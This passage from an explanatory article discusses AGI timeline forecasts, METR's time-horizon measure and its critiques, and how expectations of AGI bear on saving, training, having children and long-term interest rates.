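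The forecasters were reasonable to change their minds, but perhaps not by that much. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. Eight days after the revision, OpenAI published fuller data and found only a small increase in its models' rate of progress on a similar measure. Anthropic may be ahead, but a forecast that moved by years because of one company's secret data should move part of the way back when another company's data are less dramatic.

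In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50 per cent. He also thinks many people who revised their forecasts after METR published its findings were correcting an earlier failure to react, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal speed for months. If he is right, those forecasters broke the rule about predictable shifts, because they could have foreseen the findings and should have revised their forecasts before publication.

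### What a doubling every 3.6 months does not measure

On 20 November, METR also updated its best-known measure of progress, the time horizon. A model with a time horizon of one hour succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that horizons on METR's mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. The best public models now reach up to 27 hours. If the trend continued, they would reach 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work, in the autumn of 2028.

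The doubling time of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At this rate of growth, an error that large would shift the date at which a given horizon is reached by only about four months.

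But multiplying task length by the same factor doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) compared 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. Tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long were almost equally hard for AI, so models crossed that range without having to improve much. This makes part of the early trend a poor guide to later progress.

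A larger problem is the kind of task METR uses. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin points out that a computer could score every task in METR's original set, that none involved working with other agents, and that few penalized mistakes. METR has since added tasks that call for judgement, and models do much worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

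Horizons are also shorter on real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight. That puts the task length at which they succeed half the time at around two or three hours, not 27. But the trend is still steep. In March the agents completed only 23 per cent of the two-to-four-hour tasks, a lower share than they completed in October of tasks twice as long.

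Naam calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmark horizons at an 80 per cent success rate are 33 times as long as those for real work at OpenAI. If that ratio stayed the same, real work would lag behind the benchmark by about 18 months, which makes little difference to a lifetime question for anyone but the very old. But Naam argues that the gap is widening, in which case the delay isn't fixed. The doubling time is good evidence that AI will soon do much longer tasks of the kind a computer can check, but it doesn't establish when AI will be able to do the rest of a job.

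### Saving, training and having children

A lifetime probability is rarely the right number for a practical decision. The panel and Alexander nearly agree about whether a 20-year-old will live to see AGI, but they disagree widely about how likely it is to arrive during the years when that person will study, start a career and perhaps have children.

| Chance that AGI has arrived | Panel's dates | Alexander's dates | Average |
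|---|---|---|---|
| In 2 years, by the end of 2028 | 3% | 29% | 16% |
| In 10 years, by the end of 2036 | 15% | 55% | 35% |
| In 20 years, by the end of 2046 | 33% | 75% | 54% |
| In the lifetime of someone now aged 20 | 71% | 75% | 73% |

Nate Soares expects transformative AI to arrive soon, so has not paid into a retirement account for a decade. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI safe. According to NDTV's *Ex-Google Engineer Warns AI Could Kill Humanity In 10 Years*, Soares thinks AI will more likely than not kill everyone within ten years.

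Even that belief is a reason to save less, not to stop saving. Suppose someone divides their income between working years and an equally long retirement, earns no interest, and gains the same satisfaction from every doubling of their spending. If they were sure to reach retirement, they would save half their income. With a 50 per cent chance of reaching it they would save a third, and with a 10 per cent chance, one eleventh. Someone who already has savings or expects a state pension could sensibly save less than this, and Soares has an account from an earlier job at Google.

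A saver's decision depends on AGI's economic effects as well as on survival. Today's savings may hardly matter if AGI makes everyone rich, but they will matter more than ever if it lowers wages and the gains go mostly to people who own shares and property. An early date for AGI could therefore be a reason to save more, and someone who doesn't know which outcome to expect has a good reason to keep some savings.

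The most important consideration for training is how long it takes to pay back its cost. A two-year course that pays for itself by 2032 is a reasonable bet on either set of dates. Someone who starts ten years of medical training now has an 85 per cent chance of finishing before AGI on the panel's dates and a 45 per cent chance on Alexander's. The chance of having a job at the end could be higher than either figure, because hospitals may take years to change how they work and patients may still want human doctors.

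People deciding whether to have children face a different problem, because they can't wait indefinitely for the uncertainty to clear. On the average of the two forecasts, there is about a two in three chance that AGI won't have arrived after ten years, and by then some couples would no longer be able to conceive. The chance of AGI arriving before a child grows up also isn't enough to judge whether that child would have a good life, which depends on what AGI does and on the years before it arrives.

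Mowshowitz argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than an early arrival of AGI would leave, or if it fails when AGI takes longer. He is writing mainly about how the world should prepare, but the test also works for a household. Emptying a pension to spend the money by 2028 fails the test, and so does borrowing heavily for a qualification that pays off only after 2045. *The Personal Implications of AGI Realism* recommends avoiding needless dangers and staying healthy. This easily passes, because good health helps someone live long enough to see a late arrival and is worth having even if AGI comes early or never.

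### Do investors expect it?

If most savers thought as Soares does, borrowers would have to offer much higher interest to persuade them to lend. People who expect to die soon have little reason to save, and people who expect to be far richer would rather spend now and borrow against the future. Either belief should push up long-term real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates.

In a standard simplified model, the real interest rate is roughly the sum of people's impatience, the yearly risk of human extinction, and expected growth in spending multiplied by how strongly people prefer steady spending. If impatience is 1 per cent, extinction risk is zero, growth is 2 per cent and the multiplier is 1, the rate is 3 per cent. Growth of 10 per cent would raise it to 11 per cent, and a 5 per cent yearly extinction risk would add another five percentage points.

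The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish used this reasoning in their 2023 essay *AGI and the EMH*. Because long-term real rates were low, they concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI, whether good or bad, within about 30 years. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi studied how American bond yields moved around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. On average, long-term yields fell and stayed lower for weeks. In the simple model, that means investors came to expect slower growth or to think extreme outcomes less likely.

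Neither study covers the events of 2026, so neither can show what investors think now. Interest rates also might not reflect a belief in AGI. Someone who expects humanity to die can profit from that belief only by borrowing money and spending it first, and lenders limit how much anyone can borrow. Rates also respond to government debt, central banks and ordinary recessions. And workers who expect AGI soon and fear that AI will take their jobs might save more, which would push rates down.
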